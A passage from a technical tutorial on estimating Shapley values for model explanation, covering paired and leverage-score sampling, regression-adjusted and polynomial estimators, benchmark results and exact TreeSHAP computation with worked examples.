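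Adalina also needs less memory, because it stores a few vectors of length $d$ instead of a $d\times d$ matrix. This rarely matters much for feature attribution, since the matrix takes up only about 75 megabytes even with 3,072 features. The saving is more important when the players are training observations, which can number in the millions.

### Pairing and sampling without replacement

Paired sampling evaluates the complement $\bar S$ of every sampled coalition. In the regression, the pair then acts like a single observation of

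$$\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\approx\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)+\Delta}{2}.$$

If KernelSHAP draws only the coalitions {1} and {2} in the heart-disease example, the constraint leaves 9 for cholesterol, and the estimates are 6, 3 and 9. Adding the two complements changes them to 9, 6 and 3, much closer to the true values of 9.5, 6.5 and 2. The remaining error comes from the three-way interaction, because paired KernelSHAP, like paired orderings, is exact for value functions with no interactions among three or more features.

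Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of KernelSHAP. However, their theorem compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, and the pairs take twice as many evaluations. At an equal budget, pairing helps only if $n$ pairs have less than half the variance of $n$ single coalitions. They easily do in the example, where pairing removes the pairwise interactions that account for most of the residuals. But in the previous section's game, which is worth 1 when an odd number of features is known and −1 otherwise, pairing would double the variance at an equal budget.

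Li and colleagues derive an exact condition for when pairing helps unbiased estimators. It always helps if $v$ never changes sign, and it can hurt otherwise. Part of the benefit for these estimators comes from the difference $v(S)-v(\bar S)$, which cancels any constant in $v$. Subtracting a constant from $v$ has the same effect without the extra evaluations. In the table, pairing reduces the unbiased version's variance from 1,739 to 204, but subtracting the mean reduces it to 105. Naively combining the two gives 204 again, because pairing already cancels the constant.

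In a ten-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP with paired coalitions more efficient than permutation sampling with paired orderings, after adjusting for the number of evaluations. A pair of orderings gave a more precise estimate than a pair of coalitions but used ten times as many evaluations. However, unlike permutation sampling, KernelSHAP doesn't give exact totals for groups of features that don't interact. In the five-feature example from the previous section, it estimated the first feature's value as −0.8593 after 100 paired draws, instead of −0.8153.

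Sampling without replacement prevents repeated coalitions. With ten features, KernelSHAP puts 39 per cent of its draws on coalitions of size 1 or 9, of which there are only 20. Of 98 draws, about 38 will fall on those 20, so at least about 18 will be repeats. The SHAP software, which also uses pairing, avoids these repeats by evaluating every coalition of a given size when the budget is large enough for that size.

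### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities that match the regression weights. This choice is a heuristic, because any positive probabilities would work if the samples are reweighted to correct for them. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* instead uses leverage scores, a standard measure of how strongly each row of a regression can influence the fit. For a matrix $X$ with rows $x_i$, the leverage score of row $i$ is $x_i(X^\top X)^+x_i^\top$, where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse.

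Computing leverage scores normally requires the whole matrix, which here has $2^d-2$ rows. Symmetry makes that unnecessary:

1. Remove the constraint by writing each Shapley value as $\Delta/d$ plus a deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so the row for $S$ becomes $\sqrt{w(S)}\,\bigl(z_S-\tfrac{|S|}{d}\mathbf 1\bigr)$.
2. The vector in brackets has squared length $|S|(d-|S|)/d$.
3. The rows together cover every direction of deviation equally. If $X$ contains all of them, $X^\top X$ multiplies any vector of deviations by $1/d$, so its pseudoinverse multiplies it by $d$.
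4. The leverage score is therefore

$$\ell_S=d\cdot w(S)\cdot\frac{|S|(d-|S|)}{d}=\binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}.$$

Each of the $\binom{d}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$ has a leverage score of $1/\binom{d}{s}$, so the scores for each size add up to 1. Leverage sampling therefore draws a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$, then draws a coalition of that size uniformly. The Shapley formula also gives each size the same total weight.

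*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proposes the geometric mean of the two distributions as a compromise. It draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$. At $d=10$, the three distributions divide the draws as follows:

| Coalition sizes | KernelSHAP | Geometric mean | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
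| 1 and 9 | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| 2 and 8 | 22% | 23% | 22% |
| 3 and 7 | 17% | 20% | 22% |
| 4 and 6 | 15% | 18% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | 11% |

The gap widens with more features. At $d=100$, KernelSHAP draws 20 per cent of its coalitions from sizes 1 and 99, compared with 2 per cent for leverage sampling.

The full Leverage SHAP algorithm adds pairing and sampling without replacement. It samples about the same number of coalitions of each size, or all of them if a size has fewer than that number. With ten features and a budget of 100, it evaluates the empty and full coalitions, all 20 coalitions of sizes 1 and 9, and about 11 of each size from 2 to 8.

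Which distribution is more accurate depends on where the additive fit is poor. Let $q_s$ be the probability of drawing size $s$, and let $r_s$ be the mean squared residual over all coalitions of that size. For regression on independent draws, the leading error term that Liu and colleagues derive becomes

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|_2^2\approx\frac Vm,\qquad V=\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{d\,r_s}{q_s\,s(d-s)}.$$

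At $d=100$, KernelSHAP multiplies every $r_s$ by 10.4, while leverage sampling multiplies $r_s$ by 4 for coalitions of 50 features and by 100 for coalitions of 1 or 99 features. KernelSHAP's squared error would therefore be 2.6 times that of leverage sampling if all the residuals were in the middle sizes, and a tenth of it if they were all in sizes 1 and 99.

### Experiments on eight data sets

The October 2026 revision of *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* compares these estimators on eight data sets from the SHAP software. The models are XGBoost ensembles of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, and the true values come from TreeSHAP. Budgets range from $5d$ to $160d$, with 100 runs at each. The next table gives the mean relative squared error at $m=10d$ for every data set except Iris, which has only 16 coalitions.

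| Data set | $d$ | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, paired | SHAP software | Leverage, paired | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.030 | 0.00069 | 0.0030 | 0.00060 | 0.00025 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.059 | 0.0038 | 0.0079 | 0.0036 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.060 | 0.0064 | 0.0104 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.047 | 0.0105 | 0.0117 | 0.0064 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.027 | 0.0043 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
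| NHANES | 79 | 0.054 | 0.0077 | 0.0071 | 0.0047 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.118 | 0.0257 | 0.0231 | 0.0136 | 0.0139 |

The "SHAP software" column shows results for the optimized KernelSHAP, which uses pairing and its own way of avoiding repeats. The two columns marked "paired" sample with replacement and differ only in how they choose coalition sizes, so comparing them isolates the effect of leverage sampling. Leverage sampling reduces the error by 4 to 25 per cent on the three small data sets and by 38 to 47 per cent on the four large ones. These gains are within the range that the formula for $V$ allows, and they suggest that the residuals are mostly in the middle coalition sizes.

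Pairing has a much larger effect. Without it, Leverage SHAP's error is about 5 times as large on Communities, 10 times on Adult and 50 times on California. Sampling without replacement reduces the error by a factor of 2.4 on California and 1.6 on Diabetes, where the budget covers a large share of the coalitions. It has no clear effect with 60 or more features, because the same coalition is rarely drawn twice.

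Averaged over all budgets below full enumeration, Leverage SHAP has half the error of the SHAP software. Its error is about 75 per cent lower on the three small data sets and 35 per cent lower on the four large ones. This comparison overstates the benefit of leverage sampling. Plain paired KernelSHAP is also more accurate than the SHAP software on five of the seven data sets, so part of the gap comes from how the software draws its coalitions.

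The errors also vary widely between runs. On Communities, the middle half of the errors ranges from 0.006 to 0.021 for Leverage SHAP and from 0.009 to 0.030 for the SHAP software, so a comparison based on a few explanations could easily misrank the two.

Every model in this benchmark is a boosted ensemble of shallow trees. Chen and colleagues also used boosted trees, on eight tabular and two image data sets, and concluded that each sampling distribution has merits in different settings. Neither benchmark covers neural networks or conditional Shapley values.

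### Noisy value functions

Another experiment adds independent normal noise to every $v(S)$, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 0.0005 and 1, at $m=10d$. For $\sigma$ up to 0.1, Leverage SHAP is more accurate than plain KernelSHAP and the SHAP software on every data set, apart from the tie on Iris. From $\sigma=0.5$ upwards, its accuracy is close to that of the SHAP software, which is slightly more accurate in some settings on California, Adult and NHANES.

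The formula for $V$ explains why the advantage disappears. Noise adds $\sigma^2$ to $r_s$ at every size, and the resulting increase in $V$ is

$$2(d-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}\right)\sigma^2$$

for KernelSHAP and leverage sampling alike. Once noise dominates the residuals, the two distributions are equally good.

This experiment represents integration error if each coalition gets its own random draws. If all coalitions share the same background rows, their errors are correlated, so the result may not hold.

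### What the guarantees cover

KernelSHAP had no guarantee for a finite budget until 2025. Several analyses now provide one for KernelSHAP or related estimators, but they guarantee different things. In the table, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and the budgets are orders of magnitude without constants.

| Source | Estimator | What the budget ensures | Sufficient budget |
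|---|---|---|---|
| *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* | Leverage SHAP | Weighted squared residuals within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum | $d\log(d/\delta)+d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Regression, any distribution | Error $\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2$ below $\varepsilon$ | $V/(\delta\varepsilon^2)+M\log(d/\delta)$ |
| Liu and colleagues | KernelSHAP | $V/m$ describes the error well | $d\log^4d$ |
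| Liu and colleagues | Leverage sampling | $V/m$ describes the error well | $d\log^2d$ |
| Li and colleagues | Unbiased, KernelSHAP or leverage distribution | Error below $\varepsilon$ for bounded $v$ | $(d\log d/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ |
| Li and colleagues | Unbiased, geometric mean | Error below $\varepsilon$ for bounded $v$ | $(d/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ |

The original guarantee for Leverage SHAP concerns the quality of the regression fit, but few users care about the fit itself. A corollary bounds the relative squared error of the estimated Shapley values by $\varepsilon\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the size of the part of the value function that an additive function cannot fit, relative to the part explained by differences between the Shapley values. It is 0.74 in the heart-disease example, and its median was between 0.14 and 0.40 on the four smallest data sets. In experiments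 with value functions constructed to have larger $\gamma$, the actual errors of KernelSHAP, the SHAP software and Leverage SHAP all increased.

Chen and colleagues put KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP into one framework and gave the first such guarantee for KernelSHAP. Their sampling budget has two parts. The first, which depends on the $V$ defined above, is the number of draws needed to average out the residuals. The second ensures that the sampled coalitions determine the regression reliably, and depends on $M$, the largest value of $1/q_s$. $M$ is large if the method rarely draws some coalition size. At $d=100$, it is 99 for leverage sampling and 259 for KernelSHAP, which seldom draws coalitions of about 50 features.

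This distinction explains why the two 2026 analyses seem to disagree about whether leverage sampling needs a smaller budget. Liu and colleagues study when $V/m$ becomes a good approximation to the error of regression estimators. The approximation requires a reliable regression, so the budget needed depends on $M$ and is smaller for leverage sampling. Li and colleagues study unbiased estimators, which use the exact matrix and so don't need a reliable regression. Their bound assumes only that $v$ stays within fixed limits. In the worst case, $v$ is equally large at every coalition size, and the two distributions have the same error because they respond equally to noise.

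The geometric mean is the best distribution for that worst case, and it removes the factor $\log d$ from the bound. In practice the reduction in variance is modest. The worst-case variance is 4 per cent lower than for the other two distributions at $d=10$, and 21 per cent lower at $d=100$. However, Chen and colleagues construct a value function for which the leverage and geometric-mean distributions differ by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. Li and colleagues note that this function's values grow in proportion to $d$, which their own assumption rules out.

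None of these results can tell us how many evaluations a particular model needs, because the constants are unknown or very loose and a sufficient budget may be far larger than the necessary one. At $d=100$, the budgets from Liu and colleagues differ by a factor of 21, while leverage sampling roughly halved the error of paired KernelSHAP on Communities, which has 101 features. The bounds also focus on the choice of sampling distribution, although pairing had a much larger effect in the experiments. Only the Leverage SHAP theorem covers pairing, and it assumes that the number of coalitions of each size is random, whereas the tested program fixes these numbers in advance. All the bounds take $v$ as given, so they do not cover integration or distribution error.

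A standard error estimated from the sample is more useful for choosing $m$. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that KernelSHAP's estimates are approximately normal in large samples and derive their covariance, which can be estimated from the regression residuals. As with paired orderings, each pair counts as one observation. In an example with four features, the predicted standard deviations closely matched those from 1,000 repeated runs, even with 256 draws, the smallest sample size. But that game has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 256 draws cover them many times over. A simulation study can test the approximation with more features and a budget of $10d$ by counting how often the resulting confidence intervals contain the true Shapley values.

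## Estimators that fit a model to the value function

KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the sampled coalitions, and its error depends on how much of $v$ that function misses. A more flexible function $f(S)$ should miss less. Any function of the known features will do, as long as its own Shapley values are easy to compute. Decision trees and low-degree polynomials both qualify. Linearity then gives

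$$\phi_j(v)=\phi_j(f)+\phi_j(v-f).$$

We can compute the first term exactly and estimate the second from sampled coalitions. When $f$ fits well, $v-f$ is small, so there is little sampling noise. A poor fit adds noise, but the second term still corrects the estimate. Some estimators leave out this correction and rely entirely on the fit.

### Regression MSR

The Regression MSR estimator, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, uses maximum sample reuse (MSR) for the correction. Its variance then depends on $(v(S)-f(S))^2$ instead of $v(S)^2$. The procedure is as follows:

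1. Draw $m$ coalitions, evaluate $v$ for each, and divide them into $k$ groups. The experiments use $k=10$.
2. For each group $G_\ell$, fit a function $f^{(\ell)}$ to the coalitions in the other groups.
3. Compute the Shapley values of $f^{(\ell)}$ exactly.
4. Use the coalitions in $G_\ell$ to estimate the correction:

$$\hat\phi_j^{(\ell)}=\phi_j(f^{(\ell)})+\frac{1}{|G_\ell|}\sum_{S\in G_\ell}\frac{w_j(S)}{q(S)}\bigl[v(S)-f^{(\ell)}(S)\bigr].$$

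5. Average the $k$ estimates.

As before, $w_j(S)$ is the signed Shapley weight and $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$. Tree MSR uses boosted trees for $f$, and Linear MSR uses an additive function.

Steps 2 and 4 together are called cross-fitting. A flexible function fits its training coalitions closely, so its residuals on them are too small and a correction based on them is too weak. The held-out coalitions were not used to fit $f^{(\ell)}$, so the residuals on them give an unbiased estimate of its error.

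In the heart-disease example, suppose the training coalitions are the empty one, {1}, {2, 3} and the full one, with values 10, 16, 16 and 28. A tree that splits on age and then on blood pressure fits them exactly. It predicts 10 if neither feature is known, 16 if one is known and 28 if both are. Its Shapley values are 9 for age, 9 for blood pressure and 0 for cholesterol. Cholesterol gets 0 because it is known in the same training coalitions as blood pressure, so the tree fits them without splitting on it. The training residuals are all zero, so a correction based on them would leave the estimates unchanged.

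The tree does worse on the other four coalitions.

| Known features | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 13 | 10 | 25 | 19 |
| Tree | 16 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| Residual | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Multiplying these residuals by the signed Shapley weights gives corrections of 0.5, −2.5 and 2, which turn the estimates 9, 9 and 0 into the true values of 9.5, 6.5 and 2. With a smaller budget, we might hold out only one complementary pair and count each residual twice. The pair {2} and {1, 3} gives 11, 5 and 2, while {3} and {1, 2} gives 8, 8 and 2. Both results are wrong for the first two features, but their average equals the true values.

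This example samples without replacement, as the program does for fewer than 50 features, so the formula in step 4 changes slightly. The program counts the training residuals once and uses the held-out residuals to represent only the coalitions not used for training. Using them to represent all coalitions would bring back a bias, because residuals are larger outside the training data.

The tree also reduces the variance. If we keep the tree fixed and draw each of the eight coalitions with equal probability, the correction for age has a variance of about $6/m$, compared with $1{,}430/m$ for plain reuse and $29/m$ for permutation sampling. This comparison does not count the four evaluations used to fit the tree.

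Cross-fitting matters much less when $f$ is additive. Without it, the correction is zero and the estimator is identical to Leverage SHAP. Cross-fitting makes Linear MSR unbiased, but its average error in the experiments is 17 per cent higher than Leverage SHAP's. For trees, the paper compares the versions with and without cross-fitting on 112 combinations of data set and weighting, most of them for relatives of the Shapley value. The cross-fitted version is more accurate in 90 of them, and the error without cross-fitting is typically 1.8 times as large. The program takes 2.6 to 9.9 times as long with cross-fitting because it fits ten models instead of one.

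The paper also proves that $m=k^2d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ evaluations keep the squared error below $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of squared residuals, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $k=10$, $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is 200,000 evaluations, so the guarantee is little help in choosing how many to run.

### Results on eight data sets

The October 2026 revision of the paper tests budgets from $10d$ to $640d$ on eight tabular data sets, with ten runs at each budget. The value function takes the unknown features from a single baseline observation. The models are neural networks for the four smaller data sets and random forests for the four larger ones. Enumeration gives the true Shapley values for the neural networks, and an exact tree algorithm gives them for the random forests. The table gives the mean relative squared error at $m=40d$, in millionths.

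| Data set | $d$ | Model | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | network | 4,260 | 1,570 | 543 | 17 |
| Forest Fires | 13 | network | 233 | 70 | 79 | 29 |
| Real Estate | 15 | network | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | network | 5,870 | 2,810 | 1,910 | 620 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | forest | 1,070 | 2,300 | 973 | 314 |
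| Independent | 60 | forest | 274 | 150 | 79 | 71 |
| NHANES | 79 | forest | 27 | 13 | 9.3 | 0.033 |
| Communities | 101 | forest | 103 | 92 | 65 | 26 |
| Mean | | | 1,480 | 876 | 457 | 135 |

Tree MSR's average squared error is 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But all these errors are small. The length of the error vector is about 2.1 per cent of the length of the true vector for Leverage SHAP and 1.2 per cent for Tree MSR. The averages also depend heavily on Bike Sharing, which contributes more than half of the total for both methods. On individual data sets, the gain over Leverage SHAP ranges from a factor of 280 on NHANES to almost nothing on Independent. Leverage SHAP is more accurate on Real Estate, where every method is nearly exact.

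Tree MSR's lead grows with the budget because the tree fit keeps improving after an additive fit has stopped. The largest budget, $640d$, is less informative for Adult and Forest Fires because it exceeds the number of coalitions.

At the smaller budgets in the experiments, Tree MSR is only about as accurate as the older methods, and at around $5d$ evaluations or fewer it is less accurate than KernelSHAP. With 12 features and 60 evaluations, each set of trees is fitted to 54 coalitions. That is plenty for an additive function with 12 coefficients, but trees need many splits to reproduce even an additive pattern.

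Fitting can also take too much of the budget if a method uses separate coalitions for it. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tests this for a variant of the Shapley value. Fitting the approximation with up to $2d$ coalitions matched or improved on direct sampling, but direct sampling could be better when fitting used $5d$.

### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also fit boosted trees, but they designed their method for language models with hundreds of input features. It draws coalitions uniformly, fits the trees, and rewrites them as a sum of Fourier terms, each of which describes the joint effect of a group of features. It keeps only the largest terms, about 200 in their examples, and can then refit those to the data. If $F(T)$ is the coefficient for group $T$, the Shapley values are

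$$\phi_j=-2\sum_{T\ni j,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The method relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When a group of features had a large coefficient, over 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one feature from it also had large coefficients. Boosted trees find such patterns easily because they build interactions one split at a time. The trees did poorly in a synthetic test with ten random groups of five features and no smaller groups.

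At budgets up to about $5d$, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP, and therefore also than Tree MSR. At larger budgets, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* reports that KernelSHAP is more accurate, while the PolySHAP paper discussed below reports that the two are comparable.

ProxySPEX has no correction step, so its estimates may not converge to the true values. Fumagalli and colleagues explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that even an unlimited budget does not remove the error if the fitted function has the wrong form. Dropping the smaller Fourier terms adds another error. ProxySPEX also draws coalitions uniformly, which may reduce accuracy further. With 256 features, about 95 per cent of uniformly drawn coalitions contain between 112 and 144 features, but the Shapley formula gives every size the same total weight. Butler and colleagues measure how well the fitted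 function predicts the model's output on uniformly drawn coalitions, so a high score does not guarantee accurate Shapley values.

Newer methods keep the trees but change other steps. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extracts interactions from the trees exactly and avoids the slower Fourier calculation. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) divides credit among contributors to the training data of image generators. It keeps the whole tree ensemble but leaves out the correction, so errors in the fit carry over to its estimates.

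### Polynomial extensions of KernelSHAP

Another way to improve on the additive fit is to add interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, fit

$$f(S)=v(\text{none})+\sum_{T\subseteq S}c_T,$$

where $T$ ranges over single features and a chosen set of larger groups. The coefficients must sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$. Each group's coefficient is then divided equally among its members, so $\phi_j=\sum_{T\ni j}c_T/|T|$.

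PolySHAP needs no correction step because the best-fitting polynomial has exactly the same Shapley values as $v$ when all coalitions are evaluated and weighted as in KernelSHAP. This holds even if $v$ contains interactions that the polynomial lacks, and it also holds for KernelSHAP's additive fit. An older polynomial method, $k_{\text{ADD}}$-SHAP, also converges, but its estimates from a sample depend on the value of the empty coalition, so the PolySHAP paper recommends against it.

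The paper proves that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a regression with all pairwise terms, provided there are enough coalitions to fit them. This explains why pairing helps in so many games, including those with higher-order interactions. In the experiments, paired regressions of degree three and four also gave identical estimates, but the paper does not prove this.

Improving on paired KernelSHAP therefore requires three-way terms, and their number grows quickly. A full cubic model has 1,350 coefficients at $d=20$ and 36,050 at $d=60$, and the regression needs more evaluations than coefficients. With many features, PolySHAP can include only some of the three-way terms, and the gains are modest.

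Two other methods from 2026, *ShaplEIG* and *ShapleyOG*, fit Gaussian processes. They use the values already observed to choose which coalitions to evaluate next, whereas the other methods in this section fix their sampling scheme in advance.

### Do tree models make the test too easy?

Benchmarks that use tree models as the models to be explained may favour estimators that fit trees. Suppose the model is a decision tree and there is a single baseline observation. At each split, if the explained observation and the baseline go the same way, the split has no effect on $v$. If they go different ways, the branch depends only on whether the feature used for the split is in $S$. The value function is therefore itself a decision tree, with the presence of each feature as its inputs, so boosted trees have the right form to fit it.

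Shallow trees also limit the interactions in $v$. A path of depth four tests at most four features, so $v$ has no interactions among five or more, even when it is averaged over several baselines. The XGBoost models in the Leverage SHAP benchmark had depth four, so a boosted-tree estimator would have had two advantages on that benchmark.

The Regression MSR experiments do not use boosted trees as the models to explain, and half use neural networks. On the networks, Tree MSR's error was 31, 2.7 and 3.1 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on three data sets and 1.5 times higher on Real Estate. Its advantage therefore does not come only from tree-based true values. But these networks are for tabular data with at most 16 features, and an additive fit already works well on them.

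The PolySHAP experiments are a harder test, with image and text networks as well as random forests of ten trees with a depth of up to ten. The next table shows the mean squared error of paired KernelSHAP divided by that of the other estimator at the same budget. Values below 1 mean that KernelSHAP was more accurate.

| Game | $d$ | Model | Cubic PolySHAP | Regression MSR with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
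| Housing | 8 | forest | 140 | 13 |
| Bike | 12 | forest | 50 | 20 |
| Forest | 13 | forest | 11,000 | 380 |
| Adult | 14 | forest | 63 | 2.0 |
| Estate | 15 | forest | 1,900 | 120 |
| Cancer | 30 | forest | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| ViT9 | 9 | image network | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| ResNet18 | 14 | image network | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| DistilBERT | 14 | text network | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| ViT16 | 16 | image network | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Independent linear | 60 | forest | – | 0.8 |
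| Correlated groups | 60 | forest | – | 0.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | forest | – | 4.9 |
| Crime | 101 | forest | – | 0.95 |

Both methods gain far more on most of the small forests than on the networks, so results from tree models overstate the gains to expect on other models. Matching the form of the model cannot fully explain this difference, because cubic polynomials beat trees on the five smallest forests. A more likely explanation is that these forests have mostly low-order interactions, which a cubic captures almost completely. The image and text networks, where trees do better than cubics, probably have more high-order interactions.

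A tree-based estimator can also be inaccurate when the explained model is tree-based. With 60 correlated features, the error of Regression MSR was about six times that of KernelSHAP, although the explained model was a random forest. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to boosted trees fitting $v$ poorly. On Crime, which is the Communities data under another name, trees were slightly less accurate than KernelSHAP, whereas in the October revision they reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of 2.5. The two studies use different forests, value functions and budgets, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

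None of these experiments uses true conditional expectations. The large gains on forests may not carry over to conditional Shapley values, because dependence between features adds interactions.

### The shapiq benchmark

Most comparisons cover only explanations of individual predictions. Muschalik and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 games that also covers explaining a model's uncertainty, choosing features or ensemble members, and valuing training data. They ran every estimator in the shapiq package at a wide range of budgets and scored each by mean squared error and by precision among the top five.

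No estimator was best for every task. KernelSHAP and related regression methods were best for explaining predictions and uncertainty, and for measuring feature importance without a response variable. SVARM and its extension to interactions, which group coalitions by size, were best for valuing training data and selecting ensemble members. Permutation sampling, Owen sampling and unbiased KernelSHAP gave intermediate results.

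Muschalik and colleagues offer two related explanations. In data valuation, a coalition's worth depends strongly on its size, because more training data usually gives a better model. Grouping coalitions by size removes this source of variance. Data valuation games also have more high-order interactions, which an additive fit cannot capture.

Suppose three data providers are interchangeable, and accuracy rises by 6 points with one of them, 8 with two and 9 with all three. Each provider's Shapley value is then 3. Stratified sampling is exact once it has a sample from every stratum, because all coalitions of the same size have the same value. If KernelSHAP draws only the coalitions {1} and {2}, it estimates 6, 6 and −3. Adding their complements, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, improves the estimates to 3.5, 3.5 and 2, but an error remains because the diminishing returns create a three-way interaction.

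The 2024 ranking is out of date because the benchmark predates Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR, ProxySPEX and PolySHAP. The PolySHAP paper has since implemented PolySHAP and Regression MSR on top of shapiq and tested both on shapiq's stored image and text games. But all 15 games in that study explain individual predictions, as do all eight in the Regression MSR study, so neither study shows whether trees or polynomials can beat stratified sampling at valuing data, the task on which regression methods did worst.

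Estimators have also become easier to test on valuation games with too many players to enumerate. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) derives a formula for the main part of a data provider's Shapley value when there are many other providers. Researchers can calculate this value directly for a synthetic population with known properties and compare estimates with it. The formula is only an approximation for a finite number of providers, so the difference between an estimate and the calculated value includes the formula's own error.

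## Exact algorithms for tree models

The estimators described so far use only the model's outputs, so they have to choose which coalitions to evaluate. If the model is a decision tree or a sum of trees, an algorithm can use the splits to account for every coalition at once. The best-known such algorithm is TreeSHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents two versions of it with different value functions.

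### Why trees escape the exponential cost

An observation reaches a leaf if it passes every split on the path from the root. A tree's prediction is therefore a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the observation reaches it and zero otherwise. By linearity, a tree's Shapley values are the sums of its leaves' Shapley values, and an ensemble's are the sums over its trees.

In one leaf's game, any feature that the path does not test is a dummy and receives zero. A path of depth six tests at most six features, so its game has at most 64 distinct coalitions, whether the model has 10 features or 500. Each of these games also has a simple form. If leaf $\ell$ has value $u_\ell$ and its path tests the features $F_\ell$, then

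$$v_\ell(S)=u_\ell\prod_{j\in F_\ell\cap S}a_j\prod_{j\in F_\ell\setminus S}b_j.$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the explained observation passes all the path's splits on feature $j$, and 0 otherwise. The number $b_j$ replaces $a_j$ when feature $j$ is unknown, and the two versions of TreeSHAP compute it differently.

Because of the product form, the path-dependent algorithm doesn't need to list even the 64 coalitions. It keeps one running weight for each coalition size as it moves down the tree, because the Shapley weights depend on size. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, one explanation takes on the order of $TLD^2$ steps, compared with $TLd\,2^d$ for listing every coalition. With $d = 20$ features and depth $D = 6$, $D^2$ is 36 and $d\,2^d$ is about 21 million.

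### The interventional version, by hand

Suppose a tree predicts the percentage risk of heart disease from age and blood pressure. It first splits on age and predicts 10 for anyone under 60. It then splits the older patients on blood pressure and predicts 20 if their pressure is normal and 40 if it is high. The training data contain 100 patients.

| | Normal pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
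| Under 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 or over | 10 | 40 |

The average prediction is 23. We want to explain the prediction of 40 for an older patient with high blood pressure.

The interventional version computes marginal Shapley values one background observation at a time. It sets $b_j$ to 1 if the background observation passes all of the path's splits on $j$, and to 0 otherwise. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) derives the algorithm step by step from this starting point.

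Let $A$ be the features on the path for which only the explained observation passes, and $B$ those for which only the background observation does. The leaf then contributes its value only when every feature in $A$ is known and every feature in $B$ is unknown. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the resulting Shapley values in closed form:

$$\phi_j=\frac{u_\ell}{|A|\binom{|A|+|B|}{|A|}}\ \text{ for } j\in A,\qquad \phi_j=\frac{-u_\ell}{|B|\binom{|A|+|B|}{|B|}}\ \text{ for } j\in B.$$

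A feature receives zero if both observations pass on it. If both fail on the same feature, the whole leaf contributes nothing. For a younger background patient with normal blood pressure, the three leaves contribute as follows.

| Leaf | Value | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 60 or over, normal | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 60 or over, high | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum | | 20 | 10 |

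The sums add up to 30, the difference between the two patients' predictions. A younger background patient with high blood pressure gives 30 for age and 0 for blood pressure, an older one with normal pressure gives 0 and 20, and an older one with high pressure gives 0 and 0. Averaging over the 100 patients gives 11 for age and 6 for blood pressure.

### The path-dependent version

The path-dependent version needs no background data, because it uses the training counts stored in the tree. It follows the explained observation's branch at splits on known features, and at splits on unknown features it averages both branches, weighted by the number of training observations that took each one. For each split on $j$ along the path, $b_j$ now includes the share of training observations that took the path's branch, and these shares are multiplied together. For the leaf with value 40, the shares are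 0.5 for age and 0.8 for blood pressure, so the leaf contributes $40\times0.5\times0.8=16$ when neither feature is known.

| Leaf | None known | Age known | Pressure known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 or over, normal | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 or over, high | 16 | 32 | 20 | 40 |
| $v(S)$ | 23 | 36 | 25 | 40 |

The Shapley values are $\tfrac12(36-23)+\tfrac12(40-25)=14$ for age and $\tfrac12(25-23)+\tfrac12(40-36)=3$ for blood pressure.

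### Neither marginal nor conditional

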